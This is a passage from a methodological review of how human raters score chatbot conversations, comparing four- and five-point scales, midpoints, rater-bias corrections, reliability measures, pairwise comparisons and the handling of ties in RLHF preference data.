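where n is the number of chats the worker scored. After six chats averaging 1.5 points too high, it rises to about 1.3. In reality nobody knows the bots' quality in advance, so the researchers estimate all the M's and B's together.

The correction widened the gap between greedy and ordinary beam search from 0.11 to 0.40 and reversed the order of the two kinds of beam search. The reversal means little because the corrected averages differ by only 0.03, and calculating each from 150 random samples by itself adds an error of about 0.02. The researchers describe the two kinds as indistinguishable.

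For greedy search, the raw average's ±0.98 is the standard deviation of individual scores, whereas the corrected average's ±0.24 is the uncertainty in the average itself. The raw figure comparable to 0.24 is the standard error of the average, 0.98 / √50, or 0.14. The corrected average is therefore less certain than the raw one appears, because the researchers no longer assume that the workers' biases cancel out.

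To correct for workers who keep to 2 and 3, the model would need a second number per worker to stretch or squeeze their scores, but workers average about five conversations each, too few to estimate it well. The fourth line also treats scores as continuous and unbounded. Human chat partners have a corrected average of 3.37, and the model gives a 26% chance that an average worker would score one above 4, which ordered probit would rule out.

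### The ConvAI2 contest

Dinan and colleagues collected 100 evaluations per bot, twice as many as Kulikov and colleagues, and their bots' scores differed more. The six finalists scored 3.11, 2.68, 2.44, 2.33, 1.92 and 1.60 for enjoyment, a range of about half the scale. People scored 3.48. One of the organisers' baseline bots scored 2.44, the same as the third-placed team.

Correcting for rater bias did not change the ranking, as expected when most of the gaps between chatbots' scores are large. If the scores were about as spread out as in the other studies, the standard error of a gap would be about 0.13. The winner's lead of 0.43 is more than three times that, but third and fourth place were only 0.11 apart and could easily have swapped in a second contest.

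The winning team, Lost in Conversation, beat Hugging Face, which had come first on every automatic measure. To find out why, the organisers themselves rated a random sample of the two teams' chats from 1 to 4, without knowing which bot was which.

| Rater | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who had the chats | 2.80 | 3.29 | 0.49 |
| First organiser | 2.47 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
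| Second organiser | 2.00 | 2.71 | 0.71 |

Both organisers gave lower scores than the workers but agreed on which bot was better. They often complained that the Hugging Face bot asked too many questions, which may explain the result. In 100 conversations, it started 107 replies with a question word, compared with 12 for people. The drop in scores has at least two possible causes, since the organisers were different people from the workers and were reading chats they hadn't taken part in. A bias correction could account for the second organiser's generally lower scores, but not for a gap between the bots more than twice as large as the first organiser's.

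Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019) criticise scores of this kind in *ChatEval*, noting that nearly all the bots in an earlier evaluation on the contest's dataset were within one standard deviation of each other. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the standard deviation describes the scatter of single ratings, and the average of 100 ratings is ten times as precise as a single rating. With about 63 ratings per bot, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

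### What eight questions could tell apart

The study by See and colleagues is the largest of the three, with 28 versions of a bot. The table shows raw averages for the plain beam-search bot, the same bot adjusted to repeat itself less, and people. A fourth column gives the gain from reducing repetition.

| Question | Plain bot | Less repetitive bot | Person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 2.35 | 2.89 | 3.31 | 0.54 |
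| Interestingness | 2.35 | 2.96 | 3.23 | 0.61 |
| Listening | 2.63 | 3.25 | 3.64 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 3.23 | 3.66 | 3.66 | 0.43 |
| Making sense | 3.40 | 3.68 | 3.84 | 0.28 |
| Humanness | 1.81 | 2.50 | 3.40 | 0.69 |
| Inquisitiveness (best score 3) | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.63 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding repetition (out of 3) | 2.14 | 2.89 | 2.90 | 0.75 |

Nearly 47% of the word pairs in the plain bot's replies had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with under 5% for people. Workers rated the less repetitive bot higher than the plain bot on every question, and the gain in enjoyment was about four standard errors. The scores also show that the questions measure different things, since the less repetitive bot matched people on fluency but scored 0.9 lower on humanness.

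Smaller changes were harder to detect. See and colleagues expected bots that used rarer words to seem more interesting. In the main study, two such versions scored 3.00 and 3.06, against 2.96 for the less repetitive bot, and both gains were smaller than one standard error. But when workers read pairs of conversations and chose the more interesting speaker, they preferred these versions to the less repetitive bot 75.5% and 84.1% of the time. They also preferred a third version 56.2% of the time, although it scored lower than the less repetitive bot on the four-point scale, at 2.90.

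The researchers suggest two explanations. Interestingness is subjective, so workers are hard to calibrate against one another, and workers may have rated how interesting the task was rather than the bot. A midpoint would not obviously fix either problem. The pairwise test also had advantages unrelated to its format. It kept about 300 judgements per comparison after the researchers removed unreliable workers, whom they identified with extra comparisons between a person and the less repetitive bot.

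Workers also disagreed with See and colleagues, who had read 100 examples and picked a setting that they thought made the bot respond more closely to what its partner said. Workers rated the bot with this setting a slightly worse listener than the bot without it (3.27 against 3.37) and thought it made less sense. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers mind slightly nonsensical replies more than researchers do, and mind bland ones less.

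Correcting for rater bias had a larger effect here than in the contest. People's raw enjoyment score was 3.31, against 3.07 for the best bot, but the corrected averages were 3.04 and 2.99, which cut the lead from 0.24 to 0.05. This would happen if the workers who chatted with people were more generous than average. Corrected scores also depend on who else took part, so See and colleagues used raw scores to compare their best bot with the contest winner, and both scored 3.1.

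### Five-point ratings from Alexa users

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) analysed 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa users and Gunrock, the bot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end of each conversation, Alexa asked users how likely they were to talk to the bot again, on a scale from one to five. The users were unpaid and untrained, so they had little reason to rush through a batch of chats or to think hard about the score.

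A second set of five-point ratings shows a very different pattern. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. One of the two scenarios involved explaining things to patients, and the other involved medical decisions. The options for completeness ran from "not complete" through "moderately complete" to "fully complete". The table gives the percentage of ratings at each point, from lowest to highest.

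| Ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa users, talking to the bot again | 10.7 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 44.0 |
| Patient education, chatbot's completeness | 1.5 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Patient education, physicians' completeness | 2.0 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 21.7 | 11.2 |
| Medical decisions, chatbot's completeness | 5.1 | 30.2 | 49.3 | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| Medical decisions, physicians' completeness | 0.4 | 11.6 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 9.6 |

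Among Alexa users, the share of ratings rises steadily from 1 to 5, with no bulge at 3. Some users may still have chosen 3 because they had no clear opinion, but removing that option would affect fewer than one in six ratings and leave the 44% that are 5s unchanged. Liang and colleagues found that the conversations users rated 5 varied in quality. An expert who reviewed 50 of them gave 27 a 4 or lower.

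Two researchers with experience of chatbots also compared pairs of conversations and judged which one would make a user more likely to return. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but disagreed with the users' scores on about a third of the pairs. The disagreement rate was 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the users' scores for the two conversations differed by one point. It fell to 38% for a difference of two points, 22% for three and 16% for four.

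The users may not be to blame for all of the disagreement. They were rating their own wish to come back, which they know better than someone reading a transcript. Every conversation was also ten turns long and with the same bot, so real differences between conversations may have been small. Including only ten-turn conversations left out people who gave up early, who might have given more low scores.

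The patients chose the middle option much more often, but probably for different reasons on different questions. In the education scenario, 63% of their ratings called the chatbot's replies "moderately complete", while only 37% called them "moderately trustworthy". If the patients had chosen the middle purely out of habit, the two percentages would have been about equal. Patients may find it hard to tell what a medical explanation leaves out, so some of the "moderately complete" ratings may have come from patients who didn't know. "Moderately complete" is also a reasonable description of a reply that covers most of a question.

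Nearly half the patients' ratings were at the midpoint, but their scores could still distinguish better replies from worse ones. In the decision-making scenario, 45% of completeness ratings for physicians were above the midpoint, compared with 15% for the chatbot, and the averages were 3.42 and 2.78. Heavy use of the midpoint doesn't prevent a comparison if enough raters still choose the options on either side.

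### Scores that reach the ceiling

When most raters give the top score, a better bot can't score much higher, which is called a ceiling effect. The average shows how severe the effect is even when researchers don't publish the full distribution. On a four-point scale, anyone who doesn't give a 4 gives at most a 3, so the share of 4s must be at least the average minus 3. In See and colleagues' study, the most fluent bot averaged 3.73 for fluency, so at least 73% of the workers who rated it gave it the top score. People averaged 3.84 for making sense, so at least 84% of their ratings were 4s. These two questions left little room for higher scores in 2019, even though the bots were still easy to tell from people on humanness.

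Ratings also bunch at the top of five-point scales. *Health Ikigai* (2026) describes a chatbot that explains data from wearable devices to older people in India and suggests what to do about it. In a small pilot, agreement with statements about the bot averaged 4.76 out of 5, so at least 76% of the answers were 5s. Every participant gave a 5 to the statement that the bot stopped at an appropriate point. The confidence interval for the questions about its tone and suggestions runs from 4.50 to 5.10, beyond the highest possible score, because a formula for continuous measurements was applied to answers bunched at the end of the scale.

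Removing the midpoint doesn't give raters more options on the favourable side of a bipolar scale, which has two whether the scale has four points or five. A six-point scale has three. *Putting HUMANS first*, a 2026 study of AI systems that converse by voice, used six points. Participants scored each conversation on five aspects, including naturalness and the quality of the replies. The instructions told them to use the whole scale, with 1 and 2 for significant problems, 3 and 4 for typical performance with room for improvement, and 5 and 6 only for exceptional quality. Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing.

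These instructions leave room for higher ratings, since an ordinary good bot should get a 3 or 4. They also create something like a midpoint, because "typical" covers both central options and a participant who finds a bot average doesn't have to call it good or bad. The choice between 3 and 4 therefore means less than it would on a scale whose upper half means "good".

Raters with expert knowledge can also give fewer top scores. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested four AI models on questions from people whose partners or former partners were using technology to spy on or harass them. Experts checked the answers against trusted sources. They rated accuracy and completeness as "completely", "partially" or "minimally" satisfied, and rated each answer as safe or not safe. They judged 86% of the answers imperfect on at least one criterion.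 Crowdworkers without those sources could easily have judged many of the same answers complete.

### Recent reasons for four points, and recent noise

A recent argument for four-point scales comes from *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas posted on Reddit. Participants judged a dilemma and then rated their confidence as "uncertain", "somewhat uncertain", "somewhat certain" or "certain". The researchers wanted clear labels and no neutral option, to reduce central tendency bias. They also had evidence from an earlier stage, when annotators labelling people's certainty agreed more on a four-point scale (Krippendorff's alpha 0.69) than on a five-point one (0.58).

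Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so having fewer options doesn't by itself explain the difference. The result supports using four points, but for a different task. It is hard to say what "neither certain nor uncertain" would mean, so annotators may have disagreed about when to use the middle option. "Neither boring nor interesting" is much easier to apply to a chat. The researchers also extend the finding from trained annotators to survey participants, who had less practice with the scale.

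Better chatbots haven't made individual ratings much more consistent. In a 2026 study of *MASCOT*, a system in which several AI agents act as companions, two raters from the recruitment site Prolific judged each comparison, which gave about 50 ratings per system in each of two sets. *MASCOT* scored 0.56 points higher than its rival for helpfulness in the first set and 0.08 lower in the second. Kulikov and colleagues couldn't distinguish between their search strategies with roughly the same sample size in 2019. *MASCOT*'s averages were above 4, so the scale in that study had more than four points.

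*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to make their own decisions, had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the workers' average was higher, at 0.58. When the researchers looked at disagreements, they tended to side with the AI judge, and they suggest that workers lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each task. Collecting more ratings can average out random differences between workers, but not a gap in knowledge that most of them share.

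Other evaluators avoid short scales. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants rated replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The score, from 1 to 100, was hidden so that they wouldn't fix on round numbers. At the end, they also chose between two replies and could call a tie.

### Comparing four-point and five-point scores

The ConvAI2 winner's 3.11 is 70% of the way from 1 to 4, and the Alexa users' average of 3.74 is 68% of the way from 1 to 5. These older scores can't be used to compare the scales, because the ConvAI2 workers were paid to chat in character and rated how much they enjoyed it, while the Alexa users talked to a different bot about films at home and rated how likely they were to come back. In ConvAI2, the organisers' scores for the same chats were between 0.3 and 0.8 points lower than the workers' on the same scale, so changing the raters can affect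 scores at least as much as adding an option.

None of these studies had people score the same conversations on both a four-point and a five-point scale. They therefore can't show whether Kulikov and colleagues' workers would have clustered at 3 out of 5, or whether a midpoint would have helped them tell the search strategies apart. See and colleagues published all their chat logs, so a researcher could test this by giving the chats to new readers and randomly assigning half of the readers to each scale. The readers would probably give lower scores than the people who had the chats, as the ConvAI2 organisers did, but that would affect both groups alike.

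## Experiments comparing rating formats for generated dialogue

Several teams have compared rating formats fairly by keeping the chatbot replies the same and changing only how people judged them. They used five-point and six-point scales, free numbers, rankings, comparisons and yes-or-no labels. None of them tested a four-point scale against a five-point one. Their experiments show how much the format can affect the ratings, and how much the ratings depend on other things, such as who the raters are.

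### Six points, free numbers and ranking

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested four rating formats, each with 40 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers read 50 Reddit conversations with replies from three chatbots, and judged each reply's readability and its coherence with the conversation.

One group scored the replies from 1 to 6, a scale without a midpoint. Another ranked them from best to worst. The other two groups used magnitude estimation. They saw the reply that a person had written in the real conversation, together with its score, and gave each bot's reply any number from 0 to 999 in proportion to that reference. A reply that seemed half as readable as a reference with a score of 100 would get 50. For one of these groups the reference always scored 100, and for the other a formula calculated its score, for example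 from the length of its words and sentences. The researchers then put the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where 50 and 200 are equally far from 100.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It has two versions:

agreement = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(error))

consistency = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(error))

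Here V(replies) is the variance due to differences between replies, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being more generous than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. Suppose one rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Both put the replies in the same order with the same gaps, so consistency is 1. Agreement is 0.33, because V(replies) is 1 and V(raters) is 2.

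| Format | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 33 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference at 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 43 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32.5 |

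Santhanam and Shaikh's conclusion that the six-point scale was the least reliable format holds for agreement but not for consistency. On consistency, the scale equalled ranking for readability, and for coherence it did slightly better than ranking and magnitude estimation with a calculated reference. Agreement and consistency differ only for the six-point scale, probably because the other formats don't let some workers rate more generously than others. Everyone who ranks three replies assigns the same three ranks, and the adjustment to the magnitude estimates seems to have had a similar effect. Consistency is therefore the more relevant measure for chatbot researchers who correct for generous and harsh workers, as Kulikov and colleagues did, and only magnitude estimation with a reference of 100 is clearly ahead on it.

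Magnitude estimation with a reference of 100 may owe part of its lead to workers distinguishing less between readability and coherence. Scores for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.79 in this format, compared with 0.5 for ranking and 0.1 for the six-point scale. A readable reply can have nothing to do with the conversation, so workers who gave both qualities nearly the same score may have been rating their general impression of the reply.

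Santhanam and Shaikh do not state whether their figures describe one worker's scores or the average of all 40, but the average is more likely. When they split the six-point group into 15 slower and 25 faster workers, consistency on readability was 0.58 and 0.61, both below the 0.75 for the whole group. This would happen if the figures describe averages, since an average over fewer people is less reliable. The usual formula for the link is

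reliability of an average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. On that reading, 0.75 for 40 workers implies an r of only 0.07 for the six-point scale, and 0.95 implies 0.32 for magnitude estimation with a reference of 100. A single worker's score would then be a very weak guide to a reply's readability in either format.

### The effect of a reference reply

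Magnitude estimation differs from a six-point scale in its range of numbers and in giving workers a scored example to start from. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested the effect of that example in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They suspected anchoring, the tendency to keep judgements close to the first information one sees. All 77 workers chose their own numbers, but only some saw a reference reply with a score of 100. The researchers also varied whether the questions about readability and coherence appeared on one screen or on separate screens.

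| Questions | Reference reply | Workers | Average rating | Readability: consistency | Coherence: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | None | 18 | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| On one screen | Scored 100 | 22 | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| On separate screens | None | 18 | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| On separate screens | Scored 100 | 19 | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference pulled ratings up towards 100 and raised consistency in three of the four comparisons. Without it, ratings given as free numbers were no more consistent than six-point ratings in the earlier study, except for readability on separate screens. Much of magnitude estimation's advantage may therefore come from the reference. Researchers could add one to a four-point or five-point scale by showing workers a sample chat with its score.

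An anchor can improve judgements by giving everyone the same standard, or it can make people agree by drawing them all to the same number. The experiment can't separate these effects, partly because the workers who saw the number also saw the reply it belonged to. Both studies measured agreement among workers, not how well their scores separated the three bots. Forty-two workers preferred free numbers, and 35 preferred a scale with fixed options.

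### A slider with a test for careless workers

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers chat with a bot and then rate how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun or that the bot kept repeating itself. Workers answered on a slider from 0 to 100, with labels only at the ends, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The researchers avoided labels in between because earlier work had found that wording meant to be neutral has particular meanings.

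The researchers' main concern was careless work. Each worker chatted with six bots in random order, one of which the researchers had deliberately spoiled. It answered with random lines from its training conversations, with a run of words in each line replaced by words from another conversation. The researchers then compared each worker's scores for the spoiled bot with that worker's scores for the other five, and discarded all of the worker's scores if the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

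The test doesn't require workers to agree with one another or to know a correct score. It also catches people who give everything a high score, who would pass a check that used only good conversations. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed, and in an identical second run, 139 of 248 did. When two workers who passed rated the same set of bots, the correlation between their scores was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Agreement among workers who failed was close to random.

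Speed would not have identified the careless workers. Those who failed took slightly longer over each chat than those who passed: 7.0 minutes against 6.5 in the first run, and 7.6 against 6.9 in the second. Santhanam and Shaikh similarly found that workers who took less time than average were more consistent in three of their four formats. A spoiled bot is therefore useful in chatbot evaluations for identifying careless workers.

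Ji and colleagues also standardised the scores, subtracting each worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. If a cautious worker gives a bad bot 40 and a good one 60, while a bolder worker gives them 10 and 90, both pairs become −1 and +1. This corrects for people who avoid the ends of a scale, which Kulikov and colleagues' correction could not do. It requires many scores from each worker, and here each gave 42, rating six bots on seven statements.

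The researchers compared ten bots in each run, and each bot's average came from roughly 100 chats, as in ConvAI2. The overall averages from the two runs had a correlation of 0.969, and 82% of the conclusions about whether one bot was significantly better than another were the same. The correlation was lower for some statements, falling to 0.65 for how obvious it was that the worker was talking to a bot. The bots differed widely in quality, which makes it easier to get the same ranking twice, so the result doesn't show that the method can separate two similar bots.

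The study did not compare the slider with another format, so the slider may not be the reason the results were repeatable. Researchers could also use a deliberately degraded bot and standardised scores with a four-point scale, though four possible scores give less detail for either step. The slider also lets workers choose a score near 50, so the repeatable results came from a format that allows a neutral answer.

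### Scores, comparisons and behaviour counts

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared four formats on one set of 400 conversations. Students had chatted with four bots, 100 times with each, for about 30 turns. Experienced workers from the annotation company SurgeHQ then read the conversations and judged them in one of these ways:

- **Scores for whole conversations:** They rated eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and overall quality, from 1 to 5.
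- **Scores for single replies:** They gave every reply by the bot a score from 1 to 5 on the same eight qualities.
- **Comparisons:** They read two conversations and chose the better one on each quality, or "neither" if they couldn't tell them apart.
- **Behaviour labels:** They marked whether each reply showed particular behaviours, such as ignoring the user, contradicting something the bot had said earlier or getting a fact wrong.

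The researchers call the fourth method ABC-Eval. A bot's result for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

To see which format could distinguish between the bots, Finch and colleagues counted the statistically significant differences among the six pairs of bots. They reduced the data to 32 conversations per bot, to match the 32 comparisons they had for each pair. The table totals their counts at the 5% level. With six pairs, the eight qualities give 48 possible differences and the 16 behaviours they tried give 96.

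| Format | Significant differences | Share | Median time per conversation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for whole conversations | 18 of 48 | 38% | 2.8 |
| Scores for single replies | 26 of 48 | 54% | 19.9 |
| Comparisons | 6 of 48 | 13% | 4.4 |
| Behaviour labels | 53 of 96 | 55% | 15.2, for the labels the researchers kept |

Five-point scores separated the bots much better than comparisons did, though there were only 32 comparisons per pair. See and colleagues had about 300, and found that comparisons could detect differences that four-point scores missed. Scoring single replies revealed more differences than scoring whole conversations, but took about seven times as long. In that time, workers could score about seven times as many whole conversations, which would let researchers detect gaps about 2.7 times smaller.

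The researchers measured agreement on 100 conversations that two workers judged. Workers agreed more on most of the behaviours than on scores or comparisons, which were about equally reliable. Workers can check whether a reply contradicts an earlier one, so they rarely need a neutral option for questions like this. Training may account for some of the difference. Workers labelling behaviours practised on three prepared conversations, saw their mistakes explained and had to make fewer than two or three mistakes on the last one.

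Behaviour labels also predicted the students' own verdicts on their chats better than scores or comparisons did. Even so, Finch and colleagues suggest that scoring whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, with behaviour labels added to identify particular strengths and weaknesses. Their suggested approach therefore uses a five-point scale with a midpoint for the same kind of overall verdict that Kulikov and colleagues collected on four points. Finch and colleagues did not test whether the midpoint helped. Overall quality was also one of the weaker scores, separating only one of the six pairs of bots with 32 conversations each.

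### Changing the raters

The same team then tested how much the results depend on who does the rating. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) compares four groups' judgements of the same conversations. The students who had the chats and the SurgeHQ workers had already judged them, and the researchers added new students and developers of other chatbots.

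They measured how large a gap each group saw between two bots. For five-point scores, the gap is the difference between the bots' averages divided by the standard deviation. For comparisons, they used a related measure based on how often each bot won. The table below gives the average gap in overall quality across the pairs of bots. Its two columns can't be compared because they use different measures.

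| Raters | Number | Gap, five-point scores | Gap, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had the chats | 46 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Students who read them | 8 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| SurgeHQ workers | 32 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Chatbot developers | 3 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

All four groups saw gaps of similar size when they gave five-point scores, but when they made comparisons, the developers saw a gap nearly five times as large as the SurgeHQ workers did. Across all eight qualities, the three groups other than developers rarely differed by more than 0.2 on the five-point scale. The researchers recommend scores over comparisons because scores are steadier.

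Agreement about individual conversations was much lower. For overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha between any two groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 with scores and from 0.16 to 0.40 with comparisons. Two SurgeHQ workers agreed with each other more on comparisons (0.47) than on scores (0.29). People who disagree about single chats can still find similar average gaps between bots, because many of their disagreements cancel out.

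Using better raters could save as many ratings as removing the midpoint. By the standard formula, detecting a gap of 0.36 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 120 ratings per bot, while a gap of 0.43 takes about 85. This saving of roughly 30% equals the best result from removing the midpoint in the invented example of bots A and B. The estimate is rough because there were only three developers. Developers may also notice faults that ordinary users don't mind, and Finch and colleagues advise against using them to find out what the public thinks of a bot.

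### Yes-or-no ratings

Some evaluators remove the midpoint by offering only two options. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) paid professional writers to compose everyday conversations, such as a customer getting help with a printer. Language models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3 then wrote their own versions of the next reply, and five people judged each reply.

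The researchers chose the scales after paid pilot studies, in which they tried several ways to rate whether a reply was reasonable, including comparisons and scales with more than two options. People could not consistently rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers settled on a yes-or-no question about whether the reply was a reasonable way to continue. For similarity of style, they cut the options from five to three because participants found five confusing. They kept five for rating whether the reply had the same content as the writer's. They give no figures from the pilots, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

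The yes-or-no question hardly distinguished the models, since people called well over 80% of replies reasonable for every model except a baseline that answered at random. The researchers treat the question mainly as a check for replies that have gone badly wrong. Lopsided answers also raise the agreement expected by chance, which reaches 82% if people call 90% of replies reasonable. Average agreement corrected for chance was modest, with a kappa of 0.33.

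In the five-point question on content, the researchers' own instructions turned the middle option into a catch-all. A 3 meant "neutral", but raters were also told to give a 3 to any unreadable or incoherent reply, and at most a 3 to a reply that contained everything in the writer's version plus extra details. A 3 could therefore mean partly similar, similar but too long, or nonsense. A four-point scale would have moved these replies to other options without distinguishing them, whereas a separate box for unreadable replies would have identified the nonsense.

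Yes-or-no ratings can work better when people see several replies together. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues had workers chat with bots and either tick every appropriate reply or pick the single best one. Judging one bot's replies alone was the least sensitive method. The researchers estimated that, to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two bots shown side by side, workers would have to judge 667 turns by ticking but only 196 by picking. Much as on a scale without a midpoint, however, workers who pick must choose a reply even when both are equally good or bad, and their picks can exaggerate a small difference between bots.

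### Scale length when language models are the judges

Many researchers now use language models instead of people to score replies, which has led to new experiments on scale length. In the most relevant one, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order. The items came from six tests, one of which consists of answers to chat questions.

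The students' average scores were highly reliable on all three scales. Agreement between the students' average and the models' was best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, so it did not rise or fall steadily with scale length. The students' similar reliability across scales is weak evidence that scale length doesn't affect how reliably people rate, because averaging 12 raters hides differences between scales. If one rater's reliability is 0.5 on one scale and 0.6 on another, the averages of 12 such raters have reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.95.

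All three scales allowed fractions, so students always had a midpoint. On the 0–5 scale, which has six whole numbers and none in the middle, they could give 2.5. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers, not the number of options.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) provides evidence that the meaning of a scale's midpoint matters. Ten language models rated how toxic sentences were, on scales that included 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. Both have seven options with one in the middle, but on the −3 to 3 scale the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, measured on the 1 to 7 scale. The researchers think the models read zero as "neutral". Toxicity is unipolar, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3, and a 0 places it halfway up the scale. More detailed instructions reduced the error.

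The human raters in that study used only the scale from 1 to 7, so it doesn't show whether people make the same mistake. Still, it gives a reason to check how raters interpret a middle number before blaming the middle option itself, especially for unipolar questions such as how much someone enjoyed a chat.

### What a direct test would need

Of the scales in these experiments, Santhanam and Shaikh's six-point scale comes closest to a four-point one. They compared it with ranking and free numerical scoring, which differ from it in many ways besides the midpoint. Finch and colleagues' five-point scale, which has a midpoint, distinguished between bots and gave similar results with different raters, but a four-point scale might have done the same.

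A direct test would have to be large if removing the midpoint has an effect as small as in the invented example of bots A and B. The gap between those bots was 0.24 standard deviations with five options. With four, it was 0.20 if neutral workers split evenly and 0.29 if they had a hidden lean, so the two scales differ by about 0.045 in either direction. When separate groups use the two scales, with n ratings per bot in each group, the standard error of that difference is roughly √(4/n). Detecting it with 80% power requires

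2.8 × √(4/n) = 0.045,

which gives about 15,500 ratings of each bot on each scale. Finch and colleagues had 100 conversations per bot. Testing many pairs of bots would reduce the number needed for each pair, as would choosing bots that differ more.

Measuring agreement between raters would be cheaper. One group of 40 workers could score the same replies on four points and another group on five, as Santhanam and Shaikh's groups did with their formats. A third group using six points would help separate the effect of a midpoint from that of having more options. If the midpoint matters, the five-point scale's reliability should differ from that of the other two. If the number of options matters, reliability should rise from four to five to six points.

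## Choosing between two responses, with and without a tie

When raters compare two responses, the midpoint of the scale is a tie. For example, a bipolar scale might have the options "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Without "about the same", the task is a forced choice.

Developers use comparisons to train chatbots as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly, so how developers handle ties affects what the chatbot learns.

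### Three sets of options

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on RLHF. Every option rates one response above the other, so a rater who sees no difference has to pick 4 or 5.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which annotators chose among three strengths of preference for each response and could not call the two equally good. The researchers wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look closely at small differences. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. It was not a tie, because it didn't cover two equally good responses, and the researchers excluded the answers that used it.

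*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a tie option. Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model used stored facts about the participant for only one of the two.

| Design | Options in order | Someone who sees no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Eight points | 1 = A>>>B; 2; 3; 4 = A>B; 5 = B>A; 6; 7; 8 = B>>>A | Must pick 4 or 5 |
| Three strengths per side | −3 = Response 1 is much better than Response 2; −2 = Response 1 is better; −1 = Response 1 is slightly better; 1 = Response 2 is slightly better than Response 1; 2 = Response 2 is better; 3 = Response 2 is much better; −100 = Neither response is valid | Must pick −1 or 1 |
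| Five options with a tie | A much better; A slightly better; about the same; B slightly better; B much better | Picks "about the same" |

Lambert notes that developers usually keep only which response won on the eight-point scale before they train the reward model. A 4 from a hesitant rater then counts as much as a 1 from a confident one. Wang and colleagues tried giving a "much better" answer three times the weight of a "slightly better" one, which reduces the influence of guesses.

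### How ties return in the averages

Three to five annotators judged each pair in the Nvidia dataset. The researchers kept the three most similar answers, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which those three answers were more than two points apart. Of the rest, 22% had a rounded average of 0, a value no annotator could choose, and the researchers dropped those too.

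After the first filter, three answers can round to 0 only if all of them were "slightly better" and they split two to one, as with −1, −1 and 1, which average −0.33. About a fifth of the pairs therefore still ended up in the middle category, even though the forced-choice form did not offer it.

Forcing a choice can reveal slight preferences that several annotators share, but these are hard to distinguish from guesses when only the most similar answers are kept. If three undecided annotators each toss a coin between the two "slightly better" options, all three agree 25% of the time, and the pair stays in the dataset as a slight preference. With four annotators, the three most similar answers agree 62.5% of the time. With five, they always agree, because at least three annotators must pick the same option.

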